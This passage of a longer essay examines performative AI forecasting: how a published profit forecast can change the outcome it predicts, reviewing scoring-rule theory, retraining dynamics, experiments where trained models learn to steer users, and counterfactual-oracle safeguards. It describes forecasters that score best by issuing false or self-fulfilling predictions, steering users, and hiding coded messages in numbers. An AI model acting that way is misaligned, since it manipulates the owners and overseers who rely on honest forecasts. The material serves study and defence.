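A share price is closer to a forecast about one firm's own plans. When a company announces plans to buy another, investors' reactions give its managers an outside opinion of the deal while they can still cancel it. Luo (2005), in *Do Insiders Learn from Outsiders?*, found that the reaction predicts whether the companies complete the deal. The link was stronger where cancelling was easier and where investors were likely to know something the companies did not. Luo argued that managers were learning from the price, and that investors' ability to guess which deals would close could not explain the pattern.

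Liu and McConnell (2015) offered a less flattering explanation. They studied deals worth at least $100 million whose announcement had pushed the share price down. The more money a chief executive had lost on his own shares, and so could hope to recover by dropping the deal, the more likely he was to drop it. They thought chief executives were also protecting their reputations.

If Luo is right, managers will sometimes drop a plan because of what they learn from a number, such as an AI's forecast. If Liu and McConnell are right, a number changes managers' minds mainly when it harms them, and a forecast that only the chief executive reads does them no harm. The same forecast could influence managers much more if shareholders read it and sold their shares. Both sets of evidence concern firms abandoning one project before they commit the money, which is a much smaller step than closing a firm.

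### Managers who expected more

Evidence that a high forecast can raise results comes mostly from research on the Pygmalion effect, in which people do better because someone in charge expects them to. *Management's Ecstasy and Disparity Over Job Enrichment* (King, 1976) describes an experiment at four plants owned by a maker of clothing patterns. Two plants gave their machine crews extra tasks, and the other two rotated workers among existing tasks. In one plant of each pair, the director of manufacturing told the manager to expect a large rise in output. He told the other two managers that the change was a control measure and would not raise output.

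After a year, output had risen in all four plants, but it had risen substantially more in the two whose managers had been led to expect good results. The kind of change a plant had made had only a slight effect.

With only four plants, any local difference between them could have affected the result. The managers also heard the prediction from their boss. King thought they had learned from experience to treat such statements as what head office wanted, so it is hard to tell whether they were responding to a forecast or a target. Someone who reads a number from an AI is under no such pressure, unless the board adopts the number as a goal.

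*Ancient Pygmalion joins contemporary management* (2000), a later review, suggests that King's result was not a fluke. It pooled 17 studies of adults in management settings, with 2,874 participants. The average effect was 1.13 standard deviations, which would lift a typical performer above about 87% of the comparison group. But effects varied widely and were strongest in the military. The review called for more research in profit-making firms and in everyday work rather than training.

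These studies support the modest version of Armstrong's argument, in which an optimistic forecast encourages staff and raises profit a little, but not the story about £10 million. The hopeful managers in King's plants and the near-winners in Howell's competitions put more into what they were already doing. None of the studies records anyone cancelling every other project to bet on one, and none gave managers a number so far outside their plans that they had to look for a hidden option.

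### Giving up a sure dollar

Research on AI predictions has begun with much simpler decisions. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four online studies with 1,305 people, based on a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's problem. Participants can take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B, after hearing that an AI has already predicted their choice. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted both. Participants don't see the prediction before they choose.

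| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Whether Box B holds $3 or nothing, taking both boxes pays a dollar more, and the participant's choice cannot change what is already in Box B. But someone who believes that the AI can predict them may reason that people who take only Box B usually find $3 there, while people who take both usually find it empty. The experimenters gave no information about the AI's accuracy, and no AI was actually making predictions.

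In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, and 26 of 100 gave it up when a random wheel determined what was in Box B. Some people therefore give up the dollar for reasons unrelated to prediction, perhaps because they misread the rules. The gap was wider in the second study of 601 people, where 42% to 45% gave up the dollar with an AI and 15.3% did with a random device. Exchanging messages with a chatbot beforehand made no difference.

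In the third study, Naito and Shirado replaced the boxes with imagined situations, such as a job interview and a choice of mobile-data coupon. Participants chose the option equivalent to leaving the dollar in 10.6% of cases when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when a human expert had. Human predictions therefore also changed people's choices, if anything more than the AI's did. This makes it more reasonable to apply what is known about judges and auditors to AI forecasts, but it gives no reason to expect AI forecasts to have more influence than human ones.

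It is not clear why people gave up the dollar by taking only Box B. If the AI is right with probability q, people who take only Box B get 3q dollars on average, and people who take both boxes get 1 + 3(1 − q). Taking only Box B therefore pays more on average if q is above two-thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62%, below that threshold, and those who left the dollar rated the AI about as accurate as those who took it. Naito and Shirado suggest that people differ not only in how much they trust the predictor but also in how far they treat their own choice as tied to the prediction.

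### An accuracy record that its readers improved

In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For some participants, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the others, that they would take both boxes. Although these predictions never changed, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

The improvement came mainly from people who faced the prediction "both boxes". Box B was empty every time, so they got nothing if they took only that box, and more of them took both as the rounds went by. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that the AI was learning to predict people's choices.

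The term "self-fulfilling prophecy", which Naito and Shirado use for this, fits only loosely. By the last round, about 69% of these participants were taking both boxes. In the second study, about 85% of people did so when a random device filled the box and there was no prediction. The AI's forecast came true more often over time because people were recovering from its influence, not because it led them to do something they would otherwise have avoided.

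Participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 58% throughout, whatever they had seen. Someone whose estimate responds so little to evidence could keep trusting a bad forecaster or fail to notice a good one.

A boardroom decision differs from this task in almost every way that matters to Armstrong's argument. The participants responded to a prediction they had not seen, about their own choice, with a few dollars at stake. A manager reads the forecast before deciding, can ask for reasons and spend weeks checking it, and may face objections from colleagues. The experiment shows that some people will give up a little money to act in line with a supposed prediction, but it cannot show how many managers would close a firm to do so.

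### How good AI forecasters are

Managers have more reason to trust an AI forecast in late 2026 than they did a year earlier. In July the blogger Scott Alexander judged in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten, that the best human and AI forecasters were too close in skill to tell apart. In the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting website's contest of about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars, people took the first two places and an AI came third.

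Metaculus also compares people with standard AI models that have no special forecasting software. In May the best of these models were approaching the combined forecast of the site's users but were well behind its professional forecasters. Metaculus had earlier estimated that special software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Using that estimate, Alexander calculated in July that the best systems should catch up with the professionals in about six months.

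These contests mostly concern public events. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested forecasts about businesses. They took 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and used an AI to help write an anonymous 500-word summary of each. Language models then compared the projects two at a time and predicted which would raise more. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 people with management experience shared the same task, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects.

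| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers as a group | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and random guessing would put half the pairs in the right order. The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, since the usual test gives about a 6% chance of a lead that large arising by luck. Several other models did worse than that investor. Combining people with models, or combining several models, did not beat the best model alone. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

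An owner could reasonably use such a system to decide which of several products to launch, but its record is weaker evidence that it can forecast next year's profit. The models ranked projects by money raised within weeks, and a forecaster can rank projects correctly without knowing how much any of them will earn. Csaszar and colleagues also describe a long-standing objection from strategy scholars, who argue that the most valuable strategies rest on new theories that have no data yet, and that a system trained on existing text will tend to miss them. A contest among 30 crowdfunding projects does not test that objection. The objection concerns cases like Armstrong's forecast of £10 million, which depends on an option the owner has never considered.

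### What a good record cannot tell the owner

The owner needs to know how often the AI makes wild mistakes, which is hard to learn from a contest. In the earlier example, the owner could be 99% sure that a hidden £10 million option existed only if the AI wrongly forecast one for no more than 1 in 100,000 ordinary firms. At the usual 95% confidence level, a forecaster that made no serious mistakes on fifty questions might still make them about 6% of the time. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 forecasts without such a mistake.

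A forecast of zero profit is hard to interpret because an AI might give it for a sound business, expecting the owner to quit in response. A good contest score also doesn't show how often an AI would do this, because contest questions are mostly about events that the forecasts can't affect.

A forecaster's reputation also may not match its accuracy. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, cites a comparison of prediction markets during the 2024 American election in which the most visible market was the least accurate. Nechepurenko expects a published probability to change behaviour most when it lasts, is widely seen and is considered credible, but notes that earlier research found such effects to be mixed and often overstated. A well-known AI might therefore influence more managers than a more accurate one that few have heard of.

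Unlike the forecaster Armstrong imagined, those now on sale give reasons for their numbers. Alexander asked a system built by FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%, with reasons and 212 sources. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5–10%. An owner who received a forecast of zero profit with reasons could check whether the supposed threat was real. If the AI forecast £10 million and named the project, the owner would not have to guess which project it meant. But reasons help only if they are the ones that produced the number, and a convincing false explanation could be worse than none.

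### A forecast that its reader ignored

Alexander expects that before a well-run business starts a new product line, it and its investors will ask AI forecasters how much money the line will make. He also thinks people will accept an oddly precise number more readily from a machine than from a person. Naito and Shirado's third study suggests the opposite, though it used imagined situations, none of which involved business forecasts.

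If investors ask about an AI's forecast, managers may have to respond to it even if they don't believe it. A lender who reads that a project will earn nothing can refuse the loan, whatever the manager thinks of the AI. The project then fails for lack of money, as it might after an auditor's warning, even though no one inside the firm has changed their mind.

Alexander's own reaction suggests that a forecast alone may not be enough to change someone's course. He asked both AIs how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. People in his movement had recently put much of their money and energy into that goal. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander admitted to an "uh oh" moment but did not give up, reasoning that the question was too different from those the systems had been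 shown to forecast well. He also noticed that he had rejected the AI forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his view of the world, just as he expected other people to do.

He might have been right to carry on even if both forecasts were correct. A campaign with a 1% chance of success can be worth running if enough depends on it, and the forecasts did not show how much the campaign added to that chance. A firm's owner can't argue quite the same way against a forecast of zero average profit, because the average already includes any small chance of a large gain. But the owner can still doubt, as Alexander did, that the AI earned its reputation on similar questions.

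## Which answer a forecaster learns when its readers shape the outcome

An owner would find it harder to dismiss an AI with a good record of forecasting profits for firms like theirs. But to build that record, developers would have to grade the AI's forecasts for firms whose managers had read them, so the grades would partly depend on what those managers did next. What the AI learned would then depend on how the developers calculated and used the grades.

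### Accuracy and predictability

Suppose the grade is the squared error, (p − Y)², where p is the published forecast and Y is the profit that follows. The average profit after that forecast is g(p). The error p − Y is the sum of p − g(p), which is the same every time, and g(p) − Y, which is luck and averages zero. Squaring the sum and averaging over the luck gives

expected squared error = (p − g(p))² + variance of Y after readers see p

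If nobody reacts to its forecasts, an AI can reduce only the first term, by forecasting the true average. If people do react, it can also reduce the second term, by choosing a forecast that makes profit less variable.

The first term is zero for every self-confirming forecast, so the one followed by the least variable profit gets the best score. In the firm with three options, carrying on earned exactly £100,000, so forecasts of zero and £100,000 would both score perfectly. Real businesses are less steady. If profit from carrying on has a standard deviation of £20,000, the scores separate:

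| Forecast | What the owner does | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closes the firm | 0 |
| £100,000 | Carries on | £20,000 |
| £10 million | Bets on the long shot | £20 million |

The best-scoring forecast is now zero, and the business closes. This forecast scores well because it makes the outcome certain. A forecast that led the owner to sell the business and put the money in a fixed-rate savings account would score just as well.

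The AI's incentive to forecast zero also depends on the owner closing the firm in response. If the owner carries on after reading a forecast of zero, the forecast misses by about £100,000. With these numbers, forecasting zero scores better than forecasting £100,000 only if the owner would close more than 96% of the time. If profit had a standard deviation of £50,000, that threshold would fall to 80%. By comparison, about half of the inventors whom experts had told to stop kept spending time on their inventions. An AI that could predict its readers well might still forecast zero for the few owners it expected to close in response.

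### When a false forecast scores best

The best-scoring forecast need not come true. Suppose an AI announces a probability p that a project will succeed, and the project's chance of success is then 0.2 + 0.6p. If Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of Y is the chance of success times the chance of failure.

| Announced chance | Resulting chance | (p − g(p))² | Variance | Expected squared error |
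|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Only the forecast of 50% is self-confirming, and it gets the worst score. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are each wrong by 20 percentage points, yet they tie for the best score, even though the 0% forecast leaves the project with a 20% chance and the 100% forecast leaves it with an 80% chance. Perdomo proved that forecasts that are right on average can have the largest possible error.

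Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that the problem can arise with every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honest reports always score best when forecasts cannot affect outcomes. For every such rule, some reactions to the forecast allow only one self-confirming forecast, and it scores worse than some false one. They also proved that if the reaction is smooth and drawn at random from a broad range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming, unless it rules out an outcome completely.

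This happens because slightly exaggerating a self-confirming forecast adds only the square of a small number to the first term of the error, while the variance usually changes roughly in proportion to the exaggeration. For example, if a forecast of p makes the chance of success 0.56 + 0.2p, the self-confirming forecast is 70%. The best-scoring forecast is about 77%, which produces a chance of about 71%.

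Oesterheld and colleagues also derived a limit on the exaggeration. Let L be the most the outcome can move for each unit of change in the forecast. With squared error and two possible outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting chance is at most L times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the last example, this limit is 0.2 × 26.7 = 5.3 points, which is exactly the gap. If L is below 1, dividing the limit by 1 − L gives a limit on how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the self-confirming one. In the example, that is 6.7 points, which is also the actual distance.

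With n possible outcomes, a forecast is a list of n probabilities. If distance means the square root of the summed squared differences between two such lists, the gap is at most

L × √((n − 1)/n)

In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average gap was 0.10, equivalent to putting one outcome about seven points too high and another seven points too low.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that can make the gap arbitrarily small if L has a known upper limit. But these rules make accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might gain millions of dollars for being precise near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. The rules also still favour some self-confirming forecasts over others.

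With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. When influence is weak, the unavoidable gap shrinks no faster than in proportion to the influence. This limit matters for profit forecasts because a full one would assign probabilities to many possible results.

### What retraining looks for

In retraining, by contrast, developers collect the results that followed the last forecasts and fit a new forecaster to them. The fitting treats those results as fixed, so it doesn't reward the new forecaster for making outcomes less variable.

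In the example where the chance of success is 0.2 + 0.6p, an initial forecast of 90% leads to a success rate of 74%, so the next forecast is 74%. Later forecasts are about 64% and 59%, and they keep falling towards 50%. Retraining settles on 50%, the worst-scoring forecast in the table, because it is the only forecast that leads to a success rate equal to itself. For the company with a baseline of 6, retraining moves the forecast to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually to 10.5.

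If there are several self-confirming forecasts, which one retraining reaches depends on where the forecaster starts. In the firm with three options, a forecaster that starts at £100,000 stays there, even though zero would score better. If it starts at zero by mistake, the owner closes the firm and the next forecast is zero again. Retraining doesn't correct a forecast of zero that has already come true, though it doesn't pull other forecasts towards zero.

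### Retraining when readers react strongly

Earlier theory showed that retraining settles down if the model's influence is small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asked what happens when it is large. Hardt assumed that every outcome contains at least a small part that doesn't depend on the forecast, which he calls the stable signal. In the company model this part comes from the baseline profit b. If average profit is αb + βp, where α is the weight on the baseline and β is the strength of the feedback, the next forecast is

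(αb + βp) / (1 + δ)

The developers choose δ, a penalty on large forecasts. Such penalties are a form of *regularisation*, which developers normally use to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. Here the penalty weakens the feedback. If β is between zero and 1 + δ, the forecasts settle at αb / (1 + δ − β).

With α = 0.7, β = 0.6 and no penalty, this gives 10.5 for the company with a baseline of 6. If investors reacted twice as strongly, β would be 1.2 and the forecasts would rise without limit, from 6 to 11.4, 17.9, 25.7 and so on. A penalty of 0.5 makes them settle at 14. A company with a baseline of 12 would get 28, so the forecasts keep the companies in the right order and proportion. Hardt calls this keeping the *direction* of the signal. But the forecasts are too low, because publishing a forecast of 14 leads to a profit of 21. An investor could use the ranking to choose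 between companies, but the forecast would mislead an owner who needed to know next year's profit.

Developers who need only a ranking can instead rescale all the forecasts to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proved that this too recovers the direction of the signal, no matter how strong the positive feedback is, unless the forecasts start in exactly the opposite direction. His example is a website where an item's position on the page accounts for 90% of its clicks and its quality for 10%. Repeated training eventually ranks the items by quality, although stronger feedback slows this.

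These results assume that the feedback is equally strong for every company. Suppose a fashionable company has a baseline of 6 and feedback of 0.6, while a dull one has a baseline of 8 and feedback of 0.2. With α at 0.7 and no penalty, retraining settles on forecasts of 10.5 for the fashionable company and 7 for the dull one, reversing the order of their baselines. Hardt allows for such differences and notes that the forecasts then need not follow the underlying signal.

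Developers may not have to wait for the forecasts to settle. They can work out from the sequence 6, 7.8, 8.88 that each change is 0.6 times the one before, so β is 0.6. The part of profit that doesn't depend on the forecast is then 7.8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.2, and the self-confirming forecast is 4.2 / (1 − 0.6) = 10.5. But if β is 1.2, the same calculation gives 4.2 / (1 − 1.2) = −21. Publishing that forecast would produce a loss of 21, and the company with a baseline of 12 would lose 42. When reactions are this strong, publishing the self-confirming forecast immediately could ruin the best companies first.

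Firms that never read forecasts can draw the AI's forecast towards a single value. Suppose nine firms in ten earn whatever the AI forecasts, and the tenth ignores the forecast and earns 6. If the current forecast is p and developers fit one new forecast to all the firms' results, the new forecast is 0.6 + 0.9p. Repeating this brings the forecast to 6 from any starting point. Hardt derives the same formula for language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. A constant share of human text in the training data, even a small one, gradually brings the model back towards human text.

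Armstrong's owner doesn't fit the linear model, because most forecasts between £100,000 and £10 million change nothing, but one leads the firm to adopt a different strategy. Hardt extends the results to some curved reactions, but only where a suitable scoring formula makes the retraining rule linear again. When reactions jump, retraining may never settle. The owners who made £8 million after a forecast below £5 million and £3 million after any other would get forecasts that alternate between £8 million and £3 million forever. If the developers instead forecast the average of all past results, the forecasts would hover around £5 million without ever coming true.

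### Experiments on learning to use influence

Whether an AI learns the best-scoring forecast or merely a self-confirming one depends on whether its training can detect the effects of its influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test of this, in which a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers. Each number averages zero, so the most accurate guess for both is zero. But if the program guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. That guess is less accurate in the current round but makes the next one easier.

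Programs that learned by gradient descent, which makes small corrections to reduce the error on each guess, almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many programs at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to exaggerate, although the scoring formula hadn't changed. Gradient descent had only compared each guess with the number drawn, but the selection step compared the programs' overall results, which included any benefit from their own influence. A company that ran 20 forecasters and replaced the worst four each year with copies of the best four would be selecting forecasters in the same way.

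Removing the selection step does not always solve the problem. In another test, a program chose each round whether to give up some reward to help itself in the next round. Its designers set it to value only the current round, but when it used a common method called Q-learning, it still chose to help 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last action, so rounds in which it helped were mostly rounds in which it had just received help. It therefore credited its current action with the benefit of the previous one.

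Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommendations changed what readers liked and which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and made it change the audience more. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained this way changed the audience more only if they were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker ones could not learn to benefit from changing the audience.

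Moving programs between copies of the task, so that each program's influence benefited a different one, largely solved the problem in the two small tests but not on the news site. Moving them would not help with Armstrong's firm either, because a forecast of zero improves its own score in the same year.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, trained small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user, who then usually chose an action whose forecast looked good. The training accounted for how each forecast would change the user's choice, and the networks learned to steer the user towards actions with predictable results. Their forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, while their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The user's satisfaction stopped improving earlier and at a lower level than when Hudson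 trained the networks in a way that removed the incentive to steer.

The steering reinforced itself. If a network's forecast for an action was bad, steering the user away from that action kept the error from hurting the network's score, so training did less to correct the forecast. Networks that had already learned to steer did so less once Hudson stopped their training from taking account of the user's choice.

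Hudson built the forecast's influence on the outcome into the training, so the experiment shows what happens when training can detect that influence, not how often ordinary training would detect it. Hudson lists other ways the same behaviour could arise, including an AI that searches possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, and competition between forecasting companies.

Reinforcement learning, which Turtel and colleagues used to train their forecaster, could also detect influence if developers applied it to live questions. It makes an AI more likely to repeat forecasts that earned high rewards, whether through accuracy or influence. The AI might learn slowly, though. In the example with a chance of 0.2 + 0.6p, announcing 60% instead of 50% lowers the expected error only from 0.25 to 0.248. The AI would need results from about 10,000 projects to distinguish that gain from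 luck. Announcing 100% lowers the error to 0.20, a gain it could distinguish from luck after about 250 projects, but only if it tried such an extreme forecast often enough.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) suggests that this condition matters. In its experiments, language models traded an asset or set prices against rivals. Through reinforcement learning, the models learned whichever strategies their rivals' behaviour rewarded, but only among those they already tried readily. A forecaster that never announced zero for a healthy firm would therefore be unlikely to learn how well that forecast scores. However, the models in these experiments were not making forecasts.

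*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) comes closer to forecasting because it simulates outcomes that depend on a classifier's predictions. A model can account for its own influence by estimating the outcome under each prediction it might make. The results depended heavily on the rule for choosing among those predictions. The paper warns that such models would deliberately steer outcomes towards whatever the rule favours.

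Together these experiments make it plausible that a forecaster trained on live results would learn to use its influence. None of them involved training a language model on the profits of firms that had read its forecasts, so they don't show how quickly such a model would learn to do this or how much it would use its influence.

### A trader who profits from a cancelled project

People can also learn to profit from a firm's reaction to bad news. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, modelled a trader who makes money by persuading a firm to abandon a good investment. Suppose a project is equally likely to gain £30 million or lose £20 million. It gains £5 million on average, so a manager with no other information would go ahead. The trader only sometimes knows which result to expect, and the manager can't tell when.

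Heavy selling of the firm's shares may mean that the trader has seen bad news. With these numbers, if the trader is informed more than a third of the time, the manager does better to cancel whenever trading shows that the trader has no good news. A trader who knows nothing can take advantage of this by selling short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later:

1. The trader sells some borrowed shares while the price still includes the value of the project.
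2. The trader sells more, and the price falls.
3. The manager takes the fall as a warning and cancels the project.
4. The trader buys the shares back at the lower price and returns them.

The plan fails if the initial selling gives the trader away, because the price then falls before the trader can sell at a profit. But it is profitable on average. If the trader is informed half the time, an uninformed trader sells at the first opportunity more than 80% of the time. The project then goes ahead only one time in nine, compared with one in three if the uninformed trader waits. The project's average value to the firm falls from about £1.7 million to £0.6 million.

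Gao, Jiang and Lu, in *Manipulation, Panic Runs, and the Short Selling Ban*, describe this outcome as a self-fulfilling equilibrium. The selling works because some warnings are real, which is also why a forecast of zero can persuade an owner to quit. If selling misled managers more than it helped them, they would ignore it and the trader would lose money. In Goldstein and Guembel's model, the firm benefits on average from paying attention to share prices, even though some traders exploit that attention.

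The trick doesn't work in reverse, because a trader who bought shares to push a firm into a bad project would own part of the firm when the project lost money. An AI graded only on accuracy owns no shares, so its score can improve whether its forecast ruins or rescues a firm. But anyone who knew that a widely trusted AI was about to forecast zero profit for a listed company could sell the company's shares short and make money from the managers' reaction.

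Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang show in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage* that selling shares on bad news is less profitable when managers learn about the problem from the share price and fix it. Some investors therefore don't trade on bad news, so it reaches the share price more slowly than good news.

Goldstein and Guembel suggest that a firm could protect itself by rewarding its manager for investing, so that only very heavy selling would stop a project. Traders with no information about the project would then risk losing money by selling. The firm would sometimes complete a bad project it could have cancelled, and it would have to weigh the losses from such projects against the value of the good ones it saved.

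## Whether a different question removes the steering

The firm in Goldstein and Guembel's model protects itself by changing how it pays its manager. A firm that consults an AI can instead change the question it asks, and the AI's developers can change how they grade the answer. A good remedy would stop a forecast from bringing about its own outcome but still let the owner learn of a hidden option, such as the neglected long shot. Most of the proposals are better at preventing steering than at revealing hidden options.

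### Grading only the forecasts nobody reads

A *counterfactual forecast* is a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke worked out how to reward an AI for giving one. After the AI answers, a random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer. Usually the owner reads it, and the AI gets no reward whatever happens next. Occasionally, perhaps one time in 100, the system hides the answer, waits for the year's profit and grades the forecast against it. The reward is

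I × S

where I is 1 if nobody saw the answer and 0 if somebody did, and S is the score from a proper scoring rule. The AI can earn a reward only when its answer could not have affected the profit, so its best answer is the average profit it expects in those cases. Forecasting zero in the hope that the owner will quit gains it nothing. If the owner reads the forecast, there is no reward to win, and if nobody reads it, the firm earns its usual £100,000 and the forecast is badly wrong.

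Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on their 26 fictional companies, whose profits depend partly on what investors and customers read. The network had a single hidden layer of 128 units and learned only from its unread answers, and its error on those answers fell to zero. Its error on the answers people read stayed above zero because it had learned to forecast each company's baseline, and publishing a baseline of b leads to a profit of 1.3b. For example, the largest company has a baseline of 25 and makes 32.5 when that forecast is published.

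For Armstrong's owner, the main benefit is that a forecast of zero is again evidence about the business. An ordinary forecast of zero might mean only that the owner would quit after reading it. A counterfactual forecast rules this out because it predicts profit for a year in which the owner doesn't read it. The AI can still be wrong, but developers can now measure how often by checking the forecasts that went unread. With ordinary forecasts, a zero that led the owner to close the business needlessly would have been scored as correct.

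The method also stops penalising useful warnings. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask an AI about future risks want its predictions to prove false, because they want to prevent the harm. If an owner reads that a big customer is about to leave and finds a replacement in time, the forecast of a bad year will be wrong, but nobody will grade it. The sepsis model would benefit in the same way if its developers judged it only on patients whose doctors had not seen the forecast. But the hospital would then have to withhold some warnings, which is much harder to defend than withholding a profit forecast.

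High forecasts also mean something different. A counterfactual forecast of £10 million means that the firm would earn that much with its existing plans, so the owner should probably change very little. Cancelling every project but one might throw the profit away. For the firm with three options, the counterfactual forecast is £100,000, and the owner learns nothing from it about the long shot.

### How often somebody has to go without

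The counterfactual oracle method needs no new kind of machine learning. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, equates it with ordinary training on known answers, except that the examples are picked at random as they arise. Collecting enough examples is difficult. If the system hides one forecast in 100, 1,000 firms asking once a year supply about ten graded answers a year. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a single hidden answer to cover many questions, with the scores added together, so one unread report could test forecasts of sales, costs and wages as well as profit.

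In Holtman's version, the AI predicts what would happen if people saw only a blank screen, and the real owner always sees that prediction. The AI's records of real life contain no cases of a blank screen, so Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. An owner who asked only about the weather last March learned nothing about profit, so what happened next is a fair guide to what an owner would do without a profit forecast.

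Another method does without rewards. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes an AI that only predicts the next item in a record, where a special marker shows that nobody will read the prediction. Developers add the marker before asking for a forecast. They can also ask with and without the marker and compare the answers. For the company with a baseline of 6, the forecast would be 6 with the marker and 10.5 without it, and the gap of 4.5 measures how much publishing the forecast would change the result. A cautious developer could show owners a forecast only when the gap was small.

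### When a year without a forecast is no longer normal

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual forecast assumes nobody reads it, which is false as soon as someone does. The owner asked the question intending to read the answer, so the forecast describes a situation the owner was never going to be in. Heitzig prefers to report a set of numbers that allows for readers' reactions.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A forecast of 6 would mislead a lender who needs to know what the company will earn, since the profit will be 7.8. But an owner deciding whether to keep a business going mainly wants to know how it would do if left alone. The baseline is the right number for that, though it stops applying once the owner changes their plans.

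The first comment on *Predicting perverse donors* raised a more practical difficulty. The commenter thought that people usually want a counterfactual forecast, but warned that it works only if they would not behave too strangely without one. That condition becomes harder to meet as firms come to rely on AI. Suppose a bank renews the firm's loan only after seeing an AI's forecast. In a year when the system hides the forecast, the bank calls in the loan and the firm earns nothing. The correct counterfactual forecast is therefore zero every year, even though the firm is healthy, and the owner might again quit for no reason. The commenter suggested asking instead what would happen if the AI gave some dull default answer. If that answer were last year's profit and the bank accepted it, the loan would continue and the forecast would return to £100,000.

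Rival AIs cause a similar problem. Suppose two AIs forecast the profit of the company with a baseline of 6, and each learns only from cases in which its own answer stayed hidden but investors could still read the other's. If the second AI publishes 6, the company makes 7.8 while the first AI's answer is hidden, so the first learns to forecast 7.8. The second then learns to forecast 8.88, and their forecasts keep rising towards 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that ordinary retraining would have reached. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking a second AI the same question after hiding the first one's answer. One developer can follow that rule, but competing developers would have to hide their forecasts at the same moments.

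### Short answers from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets the AI choose only from a fixed list of answers. This easily rules out the coded number, because a choice among eight profit figures can carry only three bits of information, far fewer than the 38 or so needed to spell SUPERINT. Rounding also helps, but only if it is coarse. Rounding to the nearest £10,000 would still leave the digits for SUPE, while rounding to the nearest £1 billion would leave only the first three digits. An AI could still spread a code over a long series of short answers, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require developers to grade each answer before asking for the next, and to reward the AI for that answer alone.

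But a list of round numbers can still include zero. If the list is zero, £100,000 and £10 million, the owner reacts as before, and all three answers are still self-confirming. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this limit and recommend the design for questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the AI gives it. They say the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. A question about next year's profit is of this kind if the firm's owner might react to the forecast by quitting or gambling.

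The owner could remove zero and £10 million from the list of answers. Every remaining answer would be a profit that the existing plans could produce, and none would prompt the owner to do anything drastic. But the AI could no longer warn of a real disaster.

### A separate forecast for each option

The owner could ask for *conditional forecasts* of what the firm would earn if it carried on, if it closed and if it bet on the long shot, instead of asking what it will earn. Honest answers would be £100,000, zero and an average of £10 million, and the owner could compare them without guessing what each number meant. A forecast of zero would no longer be frightening, because it would clearly refer to closing.

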